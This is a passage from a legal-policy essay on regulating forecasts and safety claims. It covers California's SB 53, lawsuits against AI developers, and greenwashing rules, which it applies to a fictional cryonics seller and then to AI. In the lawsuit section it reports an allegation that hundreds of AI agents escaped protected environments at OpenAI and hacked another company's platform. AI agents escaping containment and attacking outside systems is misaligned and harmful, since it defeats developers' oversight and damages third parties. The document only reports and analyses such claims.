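A bare forecast of AGI by 2029 would also fall outside the ban, since it does not address the kind of risk the law covers. Even a forecast about danger might not be covered if it concerned a system that had not been built, because the law defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with the necessary computing power. However, the wording does not limit the ban to statements that play risk down, so a developer that exaggerated its model's hacking skills to impress military customers could also break the law.

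The legislature weakened the ban before passing it. Late amendments added the good-faith exception and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The maximum penalty for one violation is now about 1/81,000 of what Anthropic raised in its IPO, though a company could commit several violations.

The attorney general has a useful way to check what companies say. Large developers must send the state summaries, by default every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models. If a company tells the public that this risk is negligible while its summaries describe a serious problem, the state can compare the two. Outsiders can't, because the law exempts the summaries from public records requests.

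In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own safety framework required. OpenAI disputed this and said it was confident it had complied. A private group's accusation has no legal effect of its own, because only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

One reader commenting on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objected that the ban gives companies a reason to stop talking about catastrophic risk, because a court might call what they say misleading. The objection has some merit, especially for interviews, which companies don't have to give. But a large developer must still publish its framework and, whenever it releases a new frontier model, summarize its risk assessments and their results.

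### Older laws and claims of safety

States have also used ordinary consumer law against companies they accuse of overstating safety. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman personally on June 1, 2026, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The state asked for up to $10,000 per violation of its deceptive practices law, among other remedies. In the complaint, the Florida Attorney General blames OpenAI's "misrepresentations about ChatGPT" for suicides and for helping mass shooters. In September, Florida asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI answered that it would work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company".

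Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Florida's request was still pending in mid-November, and that eight more states had sued OpenAI in October. They want penalties and an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that the models share human values. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) cites an Axios report that on October 14 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents.

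Unlike a case over an AGI date, Florida's deception claims concern a product that people already use.

### A lawsuit built on the companies' own warnings

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) repeats the developers' warnings about catastrophe and agrees with them ("Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong") rather than accusing the companies of exaggerating.

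California's Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff sue over a business practice that some other law forbids. According to Bot Mutiny, the nonprofits list five such practices:

- letting AI systems improve themselves in repeated cycles
- developing AGI or superintelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

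The nonprofits argue that this conduct is a public nuisance, which broadly means an unreasonable interference with the health, safety or property of a whole community. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that they want a judge to bar the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best systems on the day of the complaint. They also want the judge to stop the companies from letting AI run the research that produces better AI.

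Private plaintiffs can use this law only if they have lost money or property. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. California's Supreme Court accepted that kind of loss in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), so the argument has a fair chance, provided the nonprofits spent those resources on something other than preparing the lawsuit.

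Some of the quotations are stronger evidence than others. Altman said AI will "most likely lead to the end of the world" in 2015, before OpenAI launched that December, and Elon Musk compared AI development to "summoning the demon" in 2014, years before he founded xAI. Amodei's estimate is recent and more useful to the plaintiffs. According to the complaint, he put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25%. Swenson adds the rest of the estimate, a three-in-four chance that things go well.

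When the nonprofits sued, Meta declined to comment and the other companies did not immediately respond. The companies could argue that a chief executive's guess about the future doesn't show that training a particular model breaks any law, and a judge may think that Congress should decide whether to freeze an industry. Lawyers also urged caution about such suits in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*.

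The plaintiffs probably have a stronger case about incidents than about predictions, because a court can hear evidence about an incident without deciding how likely human extinction is. They allege that in July hundreds of AI agents escaped from protected environments at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI took days to notice.

The suit also gives developers a new reason to say less about danger, which would hurt everyone who relies on their warnings. Securities law limits how much they can leave out. The complaint quotes Anthropic's amended S-1, which says an AI catastrophe could be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover. If Anthropic had omitted a risk like that from its prospectus, its shareholders might have had grounds to sue.

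## Which rules could govern claims about future capabilities

Legislators who find existing law too weak for a claim like "Revival by 2060" can draw on the rules that several governments have written for environmental advertising. It raises much the same problem, because companies win customers today with pledges due in 2040 or 2050. The table applies six options to Archive Co., the imaginary seller of a $50,000 mind archive whose own staff put the chance of revival by 2060 at 6%.

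| Rule | What Archive Co. would have to do | Main cost | True or useful claims it could suppress | Bad claims it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General deception law | Avoid misleading buyers and hold evidence for its claims | Lawsuits, and doubt until a court rules | Few, though a nervous seller may say less | Vague promises, and anything nobody sues over |
| Reasonable grounds | Produce its grounds for a forecast when someone sues | Keeping records | Hunches that turn out right | Forecasts reworded as present qualities |
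| Plan and outside check | Publish a realistic plan and pay an expert to check it | High, and much the same for small and large sellers | Honest long shots | False claims about what the process does now |
| Specific disclosure | State prominently that revival is decades away, if it ever comes | A few lines of type | Almost none | False claims printed beside an accurate notice |
| License | Meet standards on consent, bodies and money | Fees, inspections and delay | Methods the standards did not foresee | Exaggeration by a licensed seller |
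| Sales ban | Stop selling | The whole business | Every honest offer | Sales by providers abroad |

### General deception law, case by case

The first option is to leave the law unchanged. *Carbon Reduction Commitments and Greenwashing Liability in the United States* (Husselbee, 2026) reviews how American courts have treated climate and recycling pledges under state consumer law. The results give a fair idea of how courts would treat other promises about the distant future.

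In a 2024 case about Coca-Cola's recycling goals, the District of Columbia's highest court held that a goal can also be a statement about what the company intends now. A company that tries to meet its goals and falls short is in a different position from one that "never even intended to do anything that could achieve them".

The meat company Tyson Foods pledged to reach net-zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. In February 2025 a judge in the same city let a lawsuit over the pledge go ahead, partly because Tyson was allegedly doing very little to meet it. The judge also thought Tyson could have misled consumers by not telling them that current technology was insufficient to meet the pledge. Archive Co. is in a similar position because its headline also depends on technology nobody has. Tyson settled in November 2025. For five years it may not make new or repeated claims about cutting emissions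 unless an expert acceptable to both sides verifies them.

Companies face less legal risk when their statements are vaguer. Walmart wrote on a seafood package that it was "on a path to becoming a regenerative company", and a federal judge in Illinois dismissed a claim over this phrase, calling it "corporate blather". The same judge let the customers sue over the words "100% Sustainably Sourced" on the front of the package. Archive Co. could therefore reduce its risk by replacing "Revival by 2060" with "We are on a path to ending death", even though the new wording would give buyers less information.

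Case-by-case law still allows a company to sell an unlikely outcome if it is honest about the odds. The shoe company Allbirds had published how it calculated its products' carbon footprint, and a customer sued, arguing that it should have counted more sources of emissions. A judge dismissed the case because criticizing the method did not show that Allbirds had misled anyone. If Archive Co. published the calculation behind its 6% figure, someone who sued because they would have chosen different numbers would face the same difficulty.

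The main weakness of this option is that the outcome depends on who sues and where. New York City sued Exxon, BP and Shell for portraying themselves as environmental leaders. A judge dismissed that part of the case because the city's law covers only statements made in connection with a sale, and the city had not alleged that the companies sold the clean energy they were promoting. Massachusetts has a broader statute, and a judge there let a similar case against Exxon proceed. A narrow law like New York City's could protect an AI developer whose chief executive writes essays about AGI while the company sells a chatbot, but it would not protect Archive Co., which is plainly selling what it advertises.

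### The Australian presumption

Section 4 of the Australian Consumer Law, reproduced in Australian Competition Law's *Misleading representations with respect to future matters*, treats a statement about "any future matter" as misleading if the person who made it lacked reasonable grounds. In court, the judge must assume there were no such grounds "unless evidence is adduced to the contrary", so the seller has to present evidence first.

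This shifts only part of the burden to the seller. The seller has to bring some evidence that its grounds were reasonable, but it doesn't have to prove that they were. Once it brings that evidence, the assumption falls away, and the challenger has to persuade the judge that the grounds weren't reasonable. Australian lawyers call the seller's part an evidential burden, and the legal journal Hearsay traces it to an older statute, the Trade Practices Act 1974.

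Western Australia's regulator, Consumer Protection WA, explains in *Misleading or deceptive conduct* that a prediction can be lawful even if it turns out to be wrong. It is misleading if the speaker knew it was untrue, didn't care whether it was true or had no reasonable grounds for it. Under section 4, a forecast made on reasonable grounds may still mislead for some other reason.

If a customer sued Archive Co. in Australia over "Revival by 2060", the company would have to produce its basis for the date. If it had only the marketing department's email about focus groups, it would almost certainly lose. Producing the 6% calculation would meet the evidential burden but damage the company's case, because a 6% estimate is a reason to doubt the headline. In the United States, the customer would first have to show that the headline implied some basis for the date, then find out what the basis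 was.

An honest seller can comply with little effort by writing and keeping a dated memo that explains the forecast. The rule discourages sellers from advertising pure hunches, some of which come true, but buyers lose little if sellers have to label them as hunches.

The statute does not define "future matter", and deciding what counts as one is the harder problem. The Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Woolworths Limited* (2019) concerned disposable dishes and cutlery that the supermarket chain Woolworths sold as "biodegradable and compostable". The national consumer regulator argued that these words were a prediction about what would happen to the products after disposal, and that Woolworths had no reasonable grounds for it. As a fallback, the regulator argued that the labels were misleading in the ordinary way.

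The regulator lost in 2019 and again on appeal in 2020. Herbert Smith Freehills' *Predicting the future for green claims* explains that the case depended on whether the label was a statement about the future or about the product's inherent characteristics. The courts decided it described the plates' inherent characteristics, so the presumption did not apply.

This distinction gives a seller of speculative technology a way to avoid section 4. Archive Co. could drop the date and sell a "revivable" brain. Nectome's claim to preserve all the information a revival would need already takes this form, as did Tesla's claim that its cars had the hardware for full self-driving. A challenger would have to prove such a claim misleading without relying on section 4.

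It is tolerable for the presumption in section 4 to miss a claim that a plate is compostable, because someone can test the plate by putting it in compost. No comparable test exists for a claim that a brain can be revived. A legislature that copied section 4 should therefore define a future matter to include any statement that a product already has what a technology that has not been invented will need. Otherwise the presumption would miss the claims that are hardest for a buyer to check.

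### The European plan and outside check

The European Union requires much more, but only for environmental claims. Under *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024), which member states have had to apply since September 27, 2026, a company that advertises its future environmental performance must have a detailed, realistic public plan with measurable targets, deadlines and the resources to carry it out. An independent expert must verify the plan regularly, and consumers must be able to see the findings. A claim that doesn't meet these requirements counts as misleading if it is likely to affect what consumers buy.

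Lawyers are still working out what the check involves. Valk (2026), in *EU tightens rules on forward-looking environmental claims*, reports that the European Commission suggests a review every year or two as best practice. According to Linklaters' *EU Directive on Empowering Consumers for the Green Transition*, the Commission sets no fixed interval. The directive requires the expert to be independent and competent in environmental matters but specifies no other qualifications. Valk thinks "limited assurance" from an auditor, a lighter review than a full audit, might be enough.

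If a similar rule covered revival, Archive Co. would have to publish a budget and milestones. It might have to disclose that it spends nothing on scanning brains or running minds on computers and is relying on others to invent both, which would probably matter to a buyer who reads "Revival by 2060."

But no independent expert could honestly call the plan realistic when the company gives it a 94% chance of failing. The rule would rightly bar the headline. Read literally, it might also bar Archive Co. from saying "We think revival by 2060 is unlikely. Our rough guess is 6%", because that is also a claim about future performance without a realistic plan behind it. A legislature would need to add an exception for sellers who state low odds plainly.

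The check also favors large companies. Suppose it costs $50,000 a year (an invented figure). A company with 10 new clients a year would have to add $5,000 to each bill, while one with 1,000 would add $50.

An auditor could confirm that Archive Co. has the money it claims to have, but not that its chemicals preserve memories. The directive's rule on plans covers only claims about the future, so Archive Co. could satisfy it and still falsely claim that its process preserves every connection. Because the duty arises from making the claim, it would seem to lapse once the company stopped advertising, even though the brains already in storage would still need decades of care.

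An outside check would be more useful if it covered what exists now, such as the preserved tissue and the storage fund. Within the industry, an article in Alcor's *Cryonics 2023 2nd Quarter* (2023) argues that cryonics organizations need external review because so much is at stake for their customers.

The EU has been reluctant to go further even for environmental claims. C2C Certified (2026), a product certifier, reports that in 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal for EU-wide verification of such claims. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee (openparliament.ca) wanted a simpler and stricter rule that would treat every forward-looking environmental claim as misleading but still let companies describe what they are doing now.

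Under that rule, Archive Co. could explain its chemicals and freezers but could not discuss revival. Buyers would make their own assumptions about revival, and the company could not even warn them that it is unlikely.

### The two-year disclosure

The least burdensome new rule would require sellers to disclose one particular fact. The FTC's *Guides for the Use of Environmental Marketing Claims* (2012), known as the Green Guides, take this approach to carbon offsets, which are payments that fund emissions cuts elsewhere. The seller should disclose clearly and prominently if the cuts will not happen for two years or longer.

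The guides give the example of a travel agency that invites customers to "neutralize the carbon emissions from your flight". The money goes to projects that will not reduce emissions for two years. Customers are likely to think the reductions have happened or soon will, so the advertisement is deceptive. The agency can fix it by saying that the projects will begin reducing emissions in two years.

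The guides do not bind anyone by themselves, and the FTC must still prove deception in each case. However, Husselbee counts at least twelve states that have adopted the guides as a binding standard.

A guide for preservation companies could recommend that Archive Co. print "Nobody can revive a preserved brain. If it ever becomes possible, it will probably take decades." Printing this would cost almost nothing and would not stop the company from saying anything true.

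The carbon rule would need some changes, however, because a buyer of preservation needs to know that the benefit may never arrive. Offset buyers mainly need to know about delay, since the seller expects the reductions to happen. The phrase "more than two years away" would be true of both a 6% chance of revival in 2060 and a phone feature due in three years, and a buyer could not tell from it which purchase was safer.

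The notice would also have to appear next to the promise, in type that people read, and the promise could not contradict it. The Green Guides already warn against statements that undercut a disclosure. They also say that an advertiser with a certificate from an outside body still needs evidence, which would matter if Archive Co. put a scientific foundation's logo beside its headline.

### Licenses and bans

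Licensing lets a regulator set conditions that a company must meet before it takes anyone's money. Michigan's cemetery license covers the handling of bodies and funds, and Mohammed proposes a broader licensing system that legislators would design for cryonics.

Mohammed wants a single federal standard that states could adjust to fit their own laws. The standard would classify cryonics as biotechnology, on the reasoning that freezing sperm and embryos already counts as biotechnology. Cryonics would then come under the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, through which the Food and Drug Administration, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Agriculture share oversight.

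The standard would also make informed consent a condition of a valid cryonics contract, as it is for most medical procedures. Customers would file their contracts with local government, much as couples file marriage certificates. Mohammed proposes that legislators consult scientists, technology experts, human rights organizations and perhaps Alcor.

The consent requirement is the best part of the proposal. It would give providers a reason to explain the odds before the sale, and it would protect customers from relatives as well as sellers. Mohammed reports that in most states the next of kin can override a dead person's wishes, and that Iowa changed its law in 2013 to allow this even when there is a will. A filed contract that the law recognized would make it harder for relatives to override those wishes.

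The biotechnology classification is less convincing. The framework coordinates powers that the agencies already have, so Congress would still need to decide which agency should judge a brain-storage service and by what standard. If the agency required proof of safety and effectiveness, as is usual for a new drug, the licensing requirement would amount to a ban, because nobody can show that preservation leads to revival.

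Mohammed also suggests revising the model law on anatomical gifts so that it recognizes cryonics providers as recipients of bodies. Providers would gain a clearer right to the bodies and would have to follow the same restrictions as other recipients. Mohammed ranks this option second because each state can reject or alter the model law and revisions take a long time. The revision would also do little about what providers promise. Legal scholars in India, which has no cryonics industry yet, have proposed a similar approach using their country's organ transplant law.

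Lyon (2025), in *Let's Be Cool About It*, also regards oversight as necessary for adequate consumer protection, and looks ahead to proper preservation of whole humans. A legislature that waits until preservation demonstrably works will have something concrete to measure, but customers who bought when the uncertainty was greatest will have had no protection.

Somebody also has to hold the provider to its contract once the customer is dead. Della Giustina (2026) notes in *Consumer Protection and Cryonics* that cryonics raises deep questions about personhood and contractual identity. A licensing board could have the power to enforce the contract on the customer's behalf without having to answer these questions.

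A sales ban like British Columbia's is easier to enforce than any of these rules, but it can apply to honest sellers as well as dishonest ones.

### How much protection buyers should have

The best argument for leaving buyers alone comes from Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor and cryonics skeptic. In Michigan Public's *What science says about Michigan lab's plan to bring frozen bodies back* (2016), he said that bringing back a brain was, for the foreseeable future, "as close to impossible as anything in science", and he called cryonics "an incredible waste of money". But he did not consider it fraud if providers were honest about what they could do, because "we let people waste money all the time".

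Greely argues that since the state lets a dying woman spend $50,000 on lottery tickets or a last cruise, it needs a good reason to forbid her to spend it on cryonics. His argument does not depend on cryonics having a real chance of working. It counts against a ban and against a license that requires proof of revival. It does not count against rules that require sellers to make disclosures or have reasonable grounds for their claims, because those rules help her decide whether the chance is worth the price.

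Early rules can also protect the companies that exist when legislators write them. An established provider can spread the cost of inspections over many customers, and it will probably help draft the technical standards. If a state had required in 2010 that every preserved brain be stored in liquid nitrogen, the rule would have looked cautious, but it would now exclude Nectome's freezers and Sparks's refrigerators whether or not their methods were better. A legislature can limit this danger by setting standards for the result, such as whether a scientist can trace the connections in a sample, and leaving the method open. The objection applies much less to a rule that requires a company to keep a memo.

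However, buyers can't learn from experience, as diners do at a bad restaurant, because neither the customer nor the relatives find out whether the purchase was worth it. Grieving families who pay to preserve a parent are also unlikely to have paid for this before.

Overconfident claims also hurt honest sellers. If Archive Co. advertises a 6% chance of revival and a competitor promises it by 2050, the competitor will probably win more customers, and Archive Co. will be under pressure to sound as confident. A compulsory notice on both companies' pages would reduce that pressure, which a lawsuit ten years later could not do.

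Preservation services would probably be best governed by a standard notice that nobody has been revived, an Australian-style presumption with a wider definition of future matters, and a license that covers only consent, the handling of bodies and the management of money. Outside experts would check the preserved tissue and the trust fund. Nobody would have to certify that revival will be possible by a date such as 2060, and informed adults could still buy the service despite the low odds.

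### Whether the same rules fit AI

An AI capability may arrive within a few years, and people can often measure it when it does. Some of the rules therefore apply better to claims about AI than to claims about preservation, while others hardly apply at all.

The reasonable-grounds rule fits these claims well. A developer that advertises a capability for next year should have test results, a trend and some account of how it chose the date. A judge can compare these with what happened soon afterwards. California already expects developers' statements about catastrophic risk to be reasonable as well as sincere. The main danger is that judges would take "reasonable" to mean "what most experts think" and punish a developer that had good reasons for an unusual forecast.

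A two-year disclosure threshold would be far too long. It would not have required Apple to give notice when it advertised a better Siri, because Apple expected to deliver the feature much sooner. A person who pays for a chatbot by the month may also cancel long before two years have passed. For software, a legislature could instead write the NAD's approach to Apple into law and require a notice for any advertised feature that does not work on the day of sale.

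A European-style plan would also be awkward. Developers would object, with some reason, that a detailed public plan would show competitors how they intend to build their next model. An annual reviewer might find that the capability had already arrived or that the company had dropped the idea. Having outsiders test the system when the company announces that it has the capability would be more useful, since testing a working system takes much less guesswork than reviewing a plan.

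Chatbot subscriptions involve nothing like the bodies and storage funds that licensing rules cover, and a ban on selling anything "on the expectation" of AGI would make little sense when subscribers already get a useful service. A legislature could instead require companies that charge separately for a feature that does not exist yet to hold the money in a separate account and refund it if they don't deliver the feature by the promised date.

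LoSavio, who paid Tesla $3,000 for self-driving software in 2017, would have been much better off under such a rule. The drawback is that the company could not use early buyers' money to build what they had paid for.

Whether a rule applies would still depend on where the claim appears. Valk notes that the European rules can cover a company's "About us" page but do not apply to communications aimed at investors, so the same sentence about AGI could need support on a website and be exempt from them in a prospectus. In the United States, the First Amendment would probably limit a presumption against forecasts to advertising. Because the federal government is hostile to state regulation of AI, a state could also more easily defend a rule covering every product sold on the promise of a future capability than one aimed at AI companies.

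Any such rule should also make the developer define AGI in the claim itself, so that a judge knows which evidence is relevant.
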